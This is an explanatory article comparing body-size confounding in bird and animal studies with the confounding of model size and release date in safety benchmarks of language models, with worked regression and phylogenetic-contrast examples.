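# Does model size confound safety comparisons between AI models? Lessons from body size in comparative biology

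## What is a size confound, in animals and in AI models?

A size confound is a mix-up between the effect of size and the effect of something else that varies with size. It is an old problem in comparative biology. Warm-blooded animals in cold places tend to be larger than their relatives in warm ones, and many other traits change with body size, so a difference between the two groups may come from climate or from size. Comparisons of AI models have the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests several dozen language models for safe behaviour and plots each model's score against its size. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and size is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The larger models score higher, but they are also newer and come from different developers than the smaller ones. Their higher scores could come from size, a year's progress in safety training,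 or the habits of particular companies, and the researcher can't tell which from the chart alone.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026) faced a size confound in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 72 language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot, gave each one 270 harmful instructions (to ignore an emergency alarm, for example), and had another AI model judge whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the larger ones broke the principles less often. Newer models also broke them less often, as did proprietary models, which companies keep on their own servers. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Release date also overlapped with developer, since the Llama family had the worst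 average violation rate, 80.7%, and all 17 of its models descend from series that Meta released in 2024. Nakao and Takemoto therefore fitted size and release date together in one regression, in addition to examining the trends separately.

Other tests give mixed results. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that safety awareness generally rises with parameter count in models that reason step by step before they answer. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found larger models safer in all five of the model series it plotted, and suggests that extra parameters may help a model learn from its safety training. But *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the reverse in Google's Gemma-3 family, where the rate of unsafe answers was 6.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 14.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model. These results do not fit easily with a simple rule that size makes models safer.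 Size may have a modest effect of its own, while other things that vary with it often have a larger one, but this is so far only a guess.

### Bergmann's rule

In 1847, the German biologist Carl Bergmann asked how body size should affect an animal's ability to keep warm. Salewski and Watt (2017), in *Bergmann's rule*, went back to his original paper, which they think later writers often misreport. Bergmann took an animal's surface as a measure of the heat it loses and its volume as a measure of the heat it makes. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so each gram of body has half as much surface to lose heat through. Surface per gram falls as mass to the power −1/3, so an animal of twice the mass has about 21% less surface per gram. A large body therefore helps an animal keep warm in the cold, while a small one helps it shed heat in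 hot conditions.

From this, Bergmann predicted that the smaller of two otherwise similar animals should live in the warmer place, and he checked the prediction on more than 300 bird species in 86 genera. Biologists now use the name Bergmann's rule for the pattern that, among closely related warm-blooded species, the larger ones tend to live in colder climates. According to Tabh and Nord, in *Temperature-dependant, developmental plasticity and its effects on Allen’s and James’ rule*, Bergmann had expected the pattern to be clearer within a single species but found it most apparent across related species. Some biologists now call the within-species version James' rule, since its causes probably differ.

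Bergmann limited his prediction to animals that are "otherwise similar" because he knew that form and behaviour also change how much heat an animal makes and loses. A bird can grow denser plumage or shelter from the wind, for example, without becoming larger. He therefore made a prediction only about the differences that come with body size, with the differences independent of size held equal. These are seldom equal in nature, which is one reason to treat the rule as a tendency with many exceptions. It is also why a biologist who compares animals across climates has to decide how to handle size.

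### Confounders, mediators and two kinds of correlation

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so produces or distorts a correlation between them. If developers build larger models and get better at safety training over time, release date can produce a correlation between size and safety even if size has no effect on safety. Release date here stands in for everything that changed over time.

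A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. If extra parameters help a model understand what a user wants, and this understanding leads it to refuse harmful requests, then understanding is a mediator between size and safety. A researcher who adjusts for it removes part of the effect under study. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis*, a methodological paper that draws on studies of British voting, explains that a mediator lies on the causal path from cause to outcome, while a confounder is associated with both but lies off that path. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* warns that researchers can find it hard to decide which role a third variable plays.

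Analysts need a causal argument to decide whether a third variable is a confounder or a mediator, because the data alone are not enough to tell them apart. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) shows that the two are statistically identical. In both cases the analyst adds the third variable to a regression and measures how much the original relationship changes. That change is bias removed if the variable is a confounder, and part of the effect removed if it is a mediator.

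Two measures of association come up throughout this literature. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) compares two orderings and ignores the distances between the values. It runs from −1, when one ordering is the exact reverse of the other, to +1, when they agree completely. With no ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The Gemma-3 family makes a convenient example. From smallest to largest, the unsafe rates that *SSP-Bench* reports are 6.2%, 8.6%, 15.6% and 14.5%. The size ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the unsafe ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Turned round so that higher means safer, the correlation between size and safety is −0.8. That sounds strong, but there are only four models. Shuffle four items at random and one time in six the orderings will agree at least this well.

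In the hospital-robot study, violation rate had a rank correlation of −0.357 with model size across 46 open-weight models and −0.612 with release date across all 72 models. Larger models and newer models therefore tended to be safer, meaning they had fewer violations. Neither correlation controls for the other variable.

Partial correlation does. It is the correlation left between two variables after a third has had its share taken out of both. One way to compute it is to predict safety from date, predict size from date, and correlate the two sets of errors: are models that are large for their date also safe for their date? With ordinary correlations r, the same quantity is

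r(size, safety | date) = [r(size, safety) − r(size, date)·r(date, safety)] / √[(1 − r(size, date)²)·(1 − r(date, safety)²)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that size correlates with safety at 0.5 and with date at 0.5, and that date correlates with safety at 0.8. The partial correlation between size and safety is then 0.1 divided by 0.52, or about 0.19, so adjusting for date removes most of the apparent relationship. However, the method adjusts only for variables the researcher has measured, and it assumes that the relationships are roughly linear.

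### How large is the bias?

A correlation indicates how tightly two things go together. For the amount by which a confound distorts an estimate, slopes are more useful, and the algebra is short. Suppose a trait depends on both size and climate:

trait = a + b·size + c·climate

Here b is the change in the trait for each unit of size when climate stays the same, and c is the change for each unit of climate when size stays the same. Suppose also that size itself changes with climate, by g units on average for each unit of climate:

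size = s + g·climate

Put the second line into the first and collect the terms:

trait = (a + b·s) + (c + b·g)·climate

So a researcher who regresses the trait on climate alone will get a slope of c + b·g instead of c. Random scatter around the two lines does not change this, as long as the scatter is unrelated to climate. The extra term b·g is called omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the trait does not depend on size (b = 0) or size does not vary with climate (g = 0). Collecting more animals does not remove the bias; it only gives a more precise estimate of c + b·g. Depending on the signs, the extra term can exaggerate a real effect, hide it or reverse it.

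Many body parts follow allometric scaling, trait = a × mass^b. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope b, so the formula above applies directly. For example, *Allometry reveals trade-offs between Bergmann’s and Allen’s rules* (Fröhlich, Kotowska and colleagues, 2023) estimated an exponent of about 0.34 for beak length, using data from nearly all the world's bird species. This is very close to 1/3, the exponent for a beak that stays in proportion as body size increases.

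Suppose, for illustration, that the natural logarithm of body mass falls by 0.02 for each degree of warming, or about 2% of mass, and that temperature has no direct effect on beak length, so c is zero. The slope of log beak length on temperature is then 0.34 × (−0.02) = −0.0068, so beaks get about 0.7% shorter per degree. A typical bird of 35.5 grams has a predicted beak length of 13.9 millimetres. Its relative in a place ten degrees warmer weighs 29 grams and has a predicted beak length of 13.0 millimetres. A biologist who measured only beak length and temperature would report that warmth shortens beaks, although the beaks are shorter only because the birds are smaller.

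The bias can also hide a response to temperature. Allen's rule is that warm-blooded animals have longer appendages in warm climates, which help them shed heat. If beaks lengthened by 0.0068 log units per degree for birds of a given mass, this would cancel the shortening due to smaller bodies in warmer climates, and beak length would show no trend with temperature.

*Complementarity in Allen's and Bergmann's rules among birds* (Baldwin, Garcia-Porta and Botero, 2023) describes a case close to this. The study covered 6,974 species in 107 bird families and at first measured bills relative to body size. By that measure, two families followed both rules, with smaller bodies and relatively larger bills in warmer places. But absolute bill size in those two families showed no significant trend. Their bills seemed larger only because their bodies were smaller, an indirect effect of Bergmann's rule.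 In the formula, c + b·g was near zero and g was negative, so c had to be positive. Baldwin and colleagues then repeated the analysis with absolute bill size, which they consider a better guide to the surface through which a bird loses heat.

Neither measure is right for every question. In the birds, climate plausibly affects body mass, which in turn affects beak length, making mass a mediator. The uncorrected slope c + b·g is then a good estimate of the total change in beak length from cold places to warm ones. It is biased only as an estimate of c, the part of the change that does not pass through body size. Much of the biological literature leaves the matter open by studying one rule at a time. Aaron Skinner reviewed 86 studies published since 2021 and found that fewer than half examined both rules together, according to an abstract the UBC Department of Zoology posted in June 2026.

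For AI models the same calculation goes through with release date in place of climate. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a safety score rises by 2 points for each tenfold increase in size, at a fixed date, and by 8 points for each year of progress, at a fixed size. Suppose also that models ten times larger are on average half a year newer. A researcher who plots score against size, and ignores date, compares models that differ by a tenfold step in size and by half a year. The slope is

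2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6

which is three times the true 2. Four of the six points belong to the calendar.

The error would matter to anyone who used the chart to make a decision. A developer who trained a model ten times larger with today's methods, expecting to gain 6 points, would gain only 2. A buyer choosing between a new model and one ten times larger but two years older would expect the larger model to be 6 points safer, but it would score 14 points lower (2 for size, minus 16 for age). The bias can also hide the effect of size. If developers had lately been releasing mostly small models, so that a tenfold increase in size meant a model three months older, the slope would be 2 − 8 × 0.25 = 0, and size would seem not to matter. Differences between developers can bias the slope too. If one company trains more carefully and also builds larger models, the slope will include some of the effect of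 that care.

### Species and models side by side

The parts of the two problems match up as follows.

| | Animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | a trait, such as beak length | safety score |
| Size | body mass | number of parameters |
| What varies along with size | climate | release date or training practice |
| Kinship | shared ancestry | model family |
| Effect that researchers usually want | climate, with size removed | size, with everything else removed |

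A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name and builds with related data and methods, such as Qwen or Llama. Its members resemble each other for reasons other than size, much as related species do. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a method from population genetics to draw family trees of language models from the text they produce. It treats a context as a gene and the words a model generates in that context as the gene's variants. The resulting trees largely match the known families.

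The parallel is only an analogy, and it concerns the statistics more than the causes. Bergmann had a physical argument for why body size should follow climate, but no such argument ties a model's size to its release date. Developers choose the number of parameters to suit their budgets and customers, and often release several sizes on the same day. The link between size and date can therefore be strong in one collection of models and absent in another, and a correction developed on one collection may not work for another.

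The two fields differ in the last row of the table. A biologist who studies climate typically wants to estimate c and treats size as the nuisance, so the unwanted term is b·g. A safety researcher often wants to estimate b and treats date as the nuisance, so the unwanted term is c·h, where h is the change in date for each unit of size (half a year in the invented example). The algebra is the same with the letters exchanged, but the errors can be very different in size. Suppose the models in that example also double in size each year on average, which is 0.3 of a tenfold step. A researcher who plots score against date alone gets a slope of 8 + 2 × 0.3 = 8.6, only slightly above the true 8, while the slope on size alone is three times too large. In this example, confounding distorts the estimate of the weaker influence far more. If release date matters more than size for safety, as the rank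 correlations in the hospital-robot study suggest but do not prove, then claims about size most need checking.

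## How do biologists separate a trait's response to climate from its scaling with body size?

Biologists commonly try to remove b·g, the part of a trait's response to climate that comes through body size, in one of three ways. They divide the trait by body size, take each species' deviation from the trait value expected for its size, or include both size and climate in one regression. The first two methods are simple but often give wrong answers. The regression can give the right answer, but only under assumptions about cause and effect that the biologist has to defend.

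Allen's rule is a good test case. In 1877, the zoologist Joel Asaph Allen proposed that warm-blooded animals have longer appendages for their body size in warm climates. The rule extends to the bones of bird wings, according to the University of Michigan's *AI vision system reveals bird wings evolved for heat regulation*.

### Dividing by size

The most intuitive correction is to divide the trait by body mass. If the trait follows allometric scaling, trait = a × mass^b, the ratio is

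trait / mass = a × mass^(b − 1)

Dividing a trait by body mass removes the effect of size only when the trait's scaling exponent, b, is exactly 1. Lengths have much lower exponents, and a beak that stays in proportion to the body has an exponent of 1/3.

Fröhlich and colleagues estimated that beak length scales as body mass to the power 0.336, so beak length per gram scales as mass to the power −0.664. This predicts 0.39 millimetres of beak per gram for a 35.5-gram bird but only 0.085 for a 355-gram bird, although their beaks are in almost the same proportion to their bodies. In the data, the ratio correlated with body mass at −0.95 for beaks and −0.61 for the tarsus, the long bone of the lower leg. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore used ratios only as a supplementary check.

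The size effect that remains in the ratio of beak length to body mass can be mistaken for a climate effect. In the invented birds, mass falls by about 2% per degree of warming, and beaks do not respond to temperature directly. Their beaks get 0.7% shorter per degree, but their beak length per gram rises by 1.3%. A biologist who used the ratio would wrongly conclude that the birds follow Allen's rule.

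Dividing by the cube root of mass would work well for beaks, whose exponent of 0.336 is almost 1/3, but less well for tarsi, whose exponent is 0.288. Choosing the right power requires estimating b first, and a regression that estimates b can also correct for size. In *Divide and conquer?*, Nakagawa, Kar and colleagues (2017) recommend taking logarithms of both trait and size and entering size as a predictor. They add that ratios often break the regression's assumption of normally distributed errors. Without logarithms, two groups with the same exponent can also seem to have different slopes just because one group is larger.

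### Taking residuals from a size regression

In the second method, the biologist predicts the trait from body size, takes the residual (the difference between the actual value and the predicted one), and then regresses the residuals on climate. In the data of Fröhlich and colleagues, the sword-billed hummingbird has a residual of 2.33 natural-log units, which means its beak is about ten times as long as predicted from its mass.

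This seems to remove size and leave everything else alone, but it also removes part of the climate effect. To see how much, put every variable on a standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r be the correlation between size and climate. Suppose the truth is

trait = b·size + c·climate + error

where the error has nothing to do with either predictor. The first step regresses the trait on size alone. Its slope is b + c·r, since size picks up some credit for the climate it travels with. Subtracting the prediction leaves

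residual = c·(climate − r·size) + error

Now regress this on climate. The covariance of climate with itself is 1 and its covariance with size is r, so the slope is

c·(1 − r·r) = c·(1 − r²)

The two-step method therefore recovers only 1 − r² of the true effect. That is 91% at r = 0.3, which many biologists would tolerate, but 51% at r = 0.7 and only 19% at r = 0.9. A larger sample does not reduce this error, which shrinks the effect towards zero whether r is positive or negative. So a residual analysis that finds no climate effect is weaker evidence against one than it looks.

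Two papers with the main title *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* criticize regressing residuals. García-Berthou (2001) found the method in 8% of the papers that the *Journal of Animal Ecology* published in 1999 and 2% of those in *Ecology*. Freckleton (2002) argued that it gives biased estimates whenever the predictors correlate with each other, as they usually do in ecological data, and that ordinary multiple regression does not.

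When biologists compare groups using residuals, the direction of the error depends on how they estimate the size slope. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) describes an older result by the statistician Scott Maxwell. The test on the residuals is too cautious if the slope is estimated from the whole sample, which agrees with the algebra above. Estimating the slope within the groups makes the test find differences too often, because it ignores the uncertainty in the correction.

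Residuals cause fewer problems as predictors than as responses. If a biologist predicts temperature from relative beak length, the residual from regressing beak length on body size, that residual is uncorrelated with size. Its slope therefore equals the slope for beak length in a regression that also includes body size. Fröhlich and colleagues used relative lengths to predict the temperatures that species live in. To estimate how beaks respond to temperature, they instead included body mass as a predictor alongside temperature.

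The same arithmetic applies to AI models. If size and release date correlate at 0.7 in a collection of models, a researcher who first regresses safety scores on size and then regresses the residuals on release date will find about half of the true effect of date.

### Putting size and climate into one regression

Multiple regression estimates both effects at once:

log(trait) = a + b·log(mass) + c·temperature

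Here c compares species of equal mass that live at different temperatures. The regression, in effect, takes the size-related part out of climate as well as out of the trait. The part of climate that remains has a variance of only 1 − r², and dividing by this smaller variance restores the missing fraction. The standard formula, which Rogell, Dowling and Husby (2019), in *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences*, give in general form, is

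c = [r(trait, climate) − r(trait, size)·r(size, climate)] / [1 − r(size, climate)²]

The top line is exactly the slope that the two-step method reports.

The correct estimate is less precise when size and climate correlate. With the same scatter around the regression, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of the estimate of c by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.7, a biologist needs about twice as many species for the same precision. At r = 1, the two effects are inseparable, however many species there are.

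Multiple regression also corrects only for measured size. Yu and colleagues stress that errors in a control variable leave some of its bias in place. Suppose a share λ of the variance in measured size is real and the rest is random error. On the standard scale, the estimate of c is then still biased by b·r·(1 − λ)/(1 − λ·r²). With r = 0.7, the uncorrected bias is 0.7b. The correction reduces this to about 0.13b if 90% of the variance in measured size is real, but only to 0.46b, or two thirds of the original bias, if half is real. Body mass is fairly easy to measure, but the problem is more serious for indirect measures of size.

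Rogell and colleagues worry instead about what the corrected number means. They re-analysed 129 estimates from 34 studies that linked brain size to an ecological factor, such as diet or habitat. Brain and body size had a median correlation of 0.938. Analysed separately, brain size and body size were related to the ecological factor in the same direction in 87% of cases. But when both were used in one regression to predict the factor, their coefficients had opposite signs in 81% of cases.

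If an ecological factor correlates with body size at 0.38 and with brain size at 0.40, the averages in those studies, its corrected effect on brain size is (0.40 − 0.938 × 0.38)/(1 − 0.38²), or about +0.05. Lowering the 0.40 to 0.34 reverses the sign, giving about −0.02. Rogell and colleagues conclude that many reported effects on relative brain size may be effects on body size. If body size evolves faster than brain size, a species whose body has recently become larger will have a small brain for its body even without selection for a small brain.

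Owls show how a trait's relative size can differ between species because body size differs. The great gray owl of the Arctic is nearly two feet long and the Central American pygmy owl is about five inches long, but their specialised beaks are almost the same size, according to UT Austin's *Relationships Between Temperature and Animals’ Sizes Has Been Clarified*.

Walmsley and Morrissey (2021), in *Causation, not collinearity*, reply that a change of sign doesn't indicate bias, because the two regressions estimate different effects. If a habitat directly shrinks brains but enlarges bodies, and larger bodies bring larger brains, then brains in that habitat can be larger overall but smaller for a given body size. A high correlation between predictors makes the estimates less precise, but they are still right on average. Walmsley and Morrissey are correct on the statistics, but the practical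 advice of Rogell and colleagues still holds, since a reader who sees only the corrected effect can't tell whether the trait or the body changed. Only five of the 34 studies had clearly tested how the ecological factor related to body size itself.

Walmsley and Morrissey raise a more serious problem, that a trait may itself affect body size. Suppose a complex habitat favours large brains, and larger brains lead to larger bodies. Holding body size fixed then removes part of the effect the biologist is looking for. If brain and body size each affect the other, neither the simple nor the multiple regression gives the direct effect. Walmsley and Morrissey derive estimators for this case, but these require knowing how brain and body size would vary together without the habitat's influence. The problem is probably smaller for beaks, because a longer beak adds little to a bird's weight.

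When size is a mediator, biologists may prefer to estimate the total effect of climate but still want the scaling exponent. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest centring log size within each group by subtracting the group's average. For example, two groups of the invented birds that live ten degrees apart differ by 0.2 in average log mass. A regression that includes uncentred log mass gives a climate effect of zero and an exponent of 0.34. After centring, the exponent is still 0.34, but the difference in log beak length between the groups is −0.068, which is the full shortening of beaks from the cold place to the warm one.

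Biologists can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if they assume different causal models. An earlier study compared how fast metabolic rate and body temperature change in birds and mammals, and concluded that the two traits evolve independently. Uyeda, Bone and colleagues (2021) re-analysed the data in *How should functional relationships be evaluated using phylogenetic comparative methods?* They tested whether the traits' values are correlated after including body mass in the regression, and found that a mammal's resting metabolic rate rises by about 10% for each degree of body temperature. In birds the estimate was 2%, with borderline statistical significance. They recommend that biologists draw their assumed causal diagram before choosing a method.

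### Beaks and legs in 9,962 bird species

Fröhlich and colleagues applied multiple regression to 99.7% of the world's bird species, from a 1.9-gram hummingbird to the 111-kilogram ostrich. They took each species' body mass, beak length and tarsus length from a public database, and used climate maps of its range to calculate five temperature measures, such as the maximum in the hottest month and the annual average. All their regressions were phylogenetic, meaning they accounted for the tendency of closely related species to resemble each other.

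Body mass fell as temperature rose on every measure used, as Bergmann's rule predicts. Temperature explained 9.0% to 11.8% of the variance in log body mass, while latitude alone explained 5.2%, which suggests that temperature matters more than latitude. *Global latitudinal gradients and the evolution of body size* reports a similar 13% for temperature in 5,496 bird species, but only 1% in mammals.

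These percentages depend heavily on how the analysis treats ancestry. In *Conformity to Bergmann's rule in birds depends on nest design and migration*, which covers about 515 species in and around Europe, temperature explains less than 1% of the variance in mass because ancestry accounts for more than 98%. Temperature explains 27% of the variance that remains after accounting for ancestry. The slope can also be substantial even when the share of variance is small. In the same analysis, average predicted mass falls from about 432 grams in the coldest breeding ranges to 283 grams in the warmest, a drop of roughly 1.4% per degree.

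Body mass dominates the appendages. In the data of Fröhlich and colleagues it explained 72.7% of the variance in log beak length and 72.5% in log tarsus length. The fitted relationships, in millimetres and grams, were

beak length = 4.20 × mass^0.336
tarsus length = 8.28 × mass^0.288

so a bird ten times heavier than another has a beak about 2.2 times as long and a tarsus 1.9 times as long.

With body mass held fixed, birds in warmer places had longer beaks, as Allen's rule predicts, but on average they had shorter tarsi, contrary to the rule. Both effects were small compared with that of size. Adding temperature raised the explained variance in beak length from 72.7% to at most 73.3%, and in tarsus length from 72.5% to at most 72.8%. Fröhlich and colleagues infer that temperature is unlikely to matter much as a confounder in studies of how appendages scale with size. But size can easily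 obscure an effect as small as that of temperature, so studies of temperature need to account for size carefully.

The average for tarsi turned out to hide two opposite trends. Allen had suspected that large animals, which overheat more easily, would need longer appendages in the heat, while small ones could manage without. To test this, Fröhlich and colleagues added an interaction, a term that lets the effect of temperature depend on mass:

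log(length) = a + b·log(mass) + c·temperature + d·log(mass)·temperature

With the interaction term, one degree of warming changes log length by c + d·log(mass), so the effect depends on body size. The coefficient d was positive for both beaks and tarsi (leg bones). Beak length showed no trend with temperature in the smallest birds and an increasingly positive trend in larger ones. Small birds had shorter legs in warm places, while large birds had longer ones. A regression without the interaction averages over these opposite leg trends, and because most birds are small, its estimated trend is negative.

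Allen's reasoning explains the pattern in large birds but not the shrinking legs of small ones, for which Fröhlich and colleagues have no mechanism. They also found that body mass fell most steeply with temperature among short-legged birds and rose among long-legged ones. This fits a trade-off in which birds cope with heat through either a smaller body or longer appendages. The main results held across 100 alternative family trees and after they adjusted for migration and range size. However, body size, beaks and legs together explained less than a fifth of the variation in the temperatures where species live. Feathers, behaviour and many other factors also help a bird keep its temperature steady.

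Fröhlich and colleagues used path analysis to treat body mass as a mediator between temperature and the appendages. Path analysis fits the regressions implied by a causal diagram and compares how well different diagrams account for the data. In one diagram, temperature affected only mass, and mass affected the appendages. In another, temperature affected the appendages directly and did not affect mass. These two diagrams did about equally well, and a third that combined both routes did clearly better. So the longer relative beaks of warm places are only partly a by-product of smaller bodies, and a correction that holds mass fixed omits the part of the response that acts through mass.

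The direction of causation is less certain. Fröhlich and colleagues also fitted diagrams that run from body mass and appendages to the temperature where a species lives, as would be the case if birds settled where their build suited them. The combined diagram fit best there too. The comparison therefore supports two links between climate and appendages, one through body mass and one independent of it, but doesn't establish which end of each link is the cause.

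### Mass and skeleton give different answers

All of these analyses measure size by body mass. In *Temperature Predicts Relative Mass but Not Size in Passerines* (2026), Probst, Berv and colleagues separated mass from skeletal size in 1,958 species of passerines, or perching birds. They found no evidence that temperature predicts skeletal size, and ancestry accounted for nearly all the variation in skeletal size. But species in colder climates were heavier than expected for their skeletal size. Probst and colleagues interpret the extra mass as a sign of better insulation and larger energy stores.

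Whether these birds follow Bergmann's rule thus depends on how size is defined. They are heavier in colder climates, but their bone measurements show no trend with temperature. In the 24 species for which Probst and colleagues could check changes within a species, relative mass had declined over time but did not follow temperature.

How body size is defined affects size correction too. Two birds could have identical skeletons and beaks, but one lives in the cold and carries 10% more mass as fat and feathers. With an exponent of 0.336, the heavier bird's predicted beak is 3.3% longer, so its actual beak counts as short for its size. Correcting for mass would therefore produce a small Allen's rule effect, while correcting for skeletal size would produce none. How much of the published evidence for Allen's rule comes from this is an open question, but it could matter when temperature adds less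 than one percentage point to the explained variance.

### When the slopes differ between groups

In their usual form, all three corrections assume that the trait scales with size in the same way in every group, but often it doesn't. Rombaut (2022), in *Allometric conservatism in the evolution of bird beaks*, studied more than 5,000 bird species and found that the relationship between beak and body size stays stable within some groups for millions of years, but that its slope and starting level occasionally shift. The leg bones in the data of Fröhlich and colleagues pose a similar problem, because the interaction equation can be read as an exponent of b + d·temperature, which leaves no single exponent for correcting birds from both warm and cold places.

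Suppose, as an invented example, that a bird's leg bone measures 10 × mass^0.30 millimetres in cold places and 8 × mass^0.40 millimetres in warm places, with mass in grams. The warm-climate bone is then 0.8 × mass^0.10 times as long as the cold-climate one. It is 6% shorter for 5-gram birds, the same length at about 9 grams, 27% longer at 100 grams, and 60% longer at 1 kilogram. If a biologist fits the same exponent to both groups, the regression gives a single climate effect that depends on which sizes are common in the sample. A second biologist with heavier birds would get a different answer, even if both calculated correctly.

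Fitting a separate line to each group describes the data properly but leaves no single difference to report. An interaction term has the same limitation, because it shows that the effect of climate depends on size but doesn't separate the two. It does give the effect of climate at any stated size, and if that effect truly varies with size, no method can accurately reduce it to one number. Other factors can also change how size and climate interact. In one freshwater amphipod, a small crustacean, predatory fish reverse the effect of temperature on how metabolic rate scales with mass.

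A simpler option is to compare only animals of nearly the same size. This requires no assumption about the shape of the scaling relationship, but it discards most of the data, and the result holds only for the sizes compared. For example, large amphipods from springs with fish have smaller gills than equally heavy amphipods from springs without fish, but small amphipods show no such difference. A biologist who compared only small amphipods would conclude that fish have no effect on gills.

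Restricting the comparison to a narrow range of masses doesn't completely remove the effect of size either. Birds within 10% of 35.5 grams span only about a fiftieth of the full range of bird masses on a logarithmic scale, but the heaviest of them still have predicted beaks 7% longer than the lightest. Ten degrees of warming changed the beaks of the invented birds by about as much. A biologist should therefore still include size in the regression, even within this range.

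The Johnson–Neyman technique uses all the data and finds the sizes at which two groups differ. Let m be log mass, measured from the average, and let the fitted difference between the groups be

D(m) = d₀ + d₁·m

Here d₀ is the difference at average size and d₁ the difference in slopes. The uncertainty of D also changes with m. If the errors in d₀ and d₁ are independent, its standard error is

SE(m) = √(SE₀² + m²·SE₁²)

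The technique finds the sizes at which D just reaches statistical significance, roughly where its absolute value is twice its standard error.

Suppose, with invented figures, that d₀ is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03, and d₁ is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02. The relevant solution is m = −0.68, which corresponds to about half the average mass. If the average is 35.5 grams, the groups differ significantly among birds heavier than about 18 grams. The other solution lies far below the mass of any living bird. Biologists have used this technique to find the range of body sizes over which habitat affects eye size in amphipods.

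In this example, the estimated difference is zero at 4.8 grams, while the boundary is at 18 grams. Between those sizes the groups probably differ, but there are too few data to show it. Four times as many birds would halve the standard errors and lower the boundary to about 10 grams, even if the birds themselves were no different.

Biologists can also estimate the scaling exponent, which is the slope on logarithmic axes, separately in many groups and test whether it varies with climate, diet or another variable. If the relationship is a straight line on those axes, the exponent does not depend on the size of the animals measured. However, each group supplies only one data point. Across three orders of small mammals, for example, metabolic rate rises most steeply with mass in the order where lifespan rises least, as theory predicts, but three points can easily line up by chance.

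## What changes when related species are not counted as independent?

Ordinary regression treats every species as independent evidence. But close relatives tend to inherit similar sizes, shapes and habitats from their shared ancestors, whether or not one of these affects another. A biologist who ignores ancestry will therefore overstate the evidence, even after correcting perfectly for body size.

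Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, illustrated the problem with 40 imaginary species, 20 descended from each of two ancestors. He simulated two traits that changed randomly and independently of each other. The ancestors diverged early and their descendants changed little afterwards, so the 40 points formed two clusters. A line fitted to all the points had a significant slope (P < 0.05), but there was no significant trend within either cluster. The two cluster averages are not evidence of a trend either, because any two points lie on a straight line. Felsenstein concluded that the data were equivalent to "more nearly 3 than 40 independent points".

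Neither rank correlation nor picking species at random solves the problem of non-independence. Rank correlation is nearly as vulnerable to it, and on the same data it came close to significance (P < 0.065). If two ancestral species each leave 100 almost identical descendants, a random sample of 50 descendants still provides effectively two independent data points.

The size of the error depends on how closely both variables follow ancestry. For groups of m species each, ordinary regression understates the variance of a slope by a factor of about

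1 + (m − 1)·u·w

where u is the correlation between members of a group in the predictor and w is their correlation in the regression's errors. With 20 species per group and both correlations at 0.9, the factor is 16.4. The standard error is then about four times too small, and 40 species are worth between two and three. If either correlation is zero, the factor is 1 and ordinary regression is safe. Shared ancestry therefore does the most damage when relatives resemble each other in the trait and also live in similar climates.

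Real data can show the same inflation. Garland et al. (2005) describe a study of 12 Australian lizard species that compared the body temperature each species prefers with the temperature at which it sprints fastest. The correlation was 0.585, above the 0.497 needed for significance in a one-tailed test with 12 independent points. To find the threshold for related species, the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets in which the two temperatures evolved along the lizards' family tree without influencing each other. The threshold rose to 0.828, so the observed correlation was no longer significant.

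### Independent contrasts on a four-species tree

Felsenstein proposed analysing differences between related species, which he called contrasts, instead of the species themselves. Sister species start from the same ancestor, so any difference between them arose after they split. If A and B are one pair of sister species and C and D are another, their contrasts are independent because each depends only on changes along that pair's own two branches.

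The method assumes that traits evolve by Brownian motion, a random walk in which each small step is equally likely to go up or down. The variance of the total change along a branch is then proportional to the branch's length.

Four species from a worked example in Garland et al. are enough to show the method. We can treat the first trait as body mass and the second as bill length, in arbitrary units.

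| Species | Body mass | Bill length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 9 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 4 |

A and B split 2 units of time ago, C and D split 4 units ago, and the lineages leading to the two pairs split 5 units ago. The calculation starts with the sister species. A is heavier than B by 1, and its bill is shorter by 0.5. The branches between them add up to 4, so the expected standard deviation of each difference is √4 = 2. Dividing the differences by 2 gives standardised contrasts of 0.5 for weight and −0.25 for bill length. For C and D, the branches add up to 8.

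The third contrast compares the two pairs. The average of A and B serves as an estimate of their ancestor, with a mass of 2.5 and a bill of 1.25, and the average of C and D gives 7 and 5. (If sister branches differ in length, the species on the shorter one gets more weight.) These are estimates and not measurements, so the method adds some uncertainty by lengthening the branch that leads to each ancestor by

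v₁·v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the two branches above it. That adds 1 to the branch of length 3 below A and B, and 2 to the branch of length 1 below C and D. The variance of the third contrast is therefore 4 + 3 = 7.

| Contrast | Mass difference | Bill difference | Variance | Standardised mass | Standardised bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
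| C − D | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| AB − CD | −4.5 | −3.75 | 7 | −1.70 | −1.42 |

The four species give three contrasts. The biologist regresses the bill contrasts on the mass contrasts and forces the line through the origin. This is because subtracting A from B instead of B from A would reverse the signs of both contrasts, which should not affect the slope. The slope is the sum of the products of the paired bill and mass contrasts divided by the sum of the squared mass contrasts, 3.29/5.14 = 0.64.

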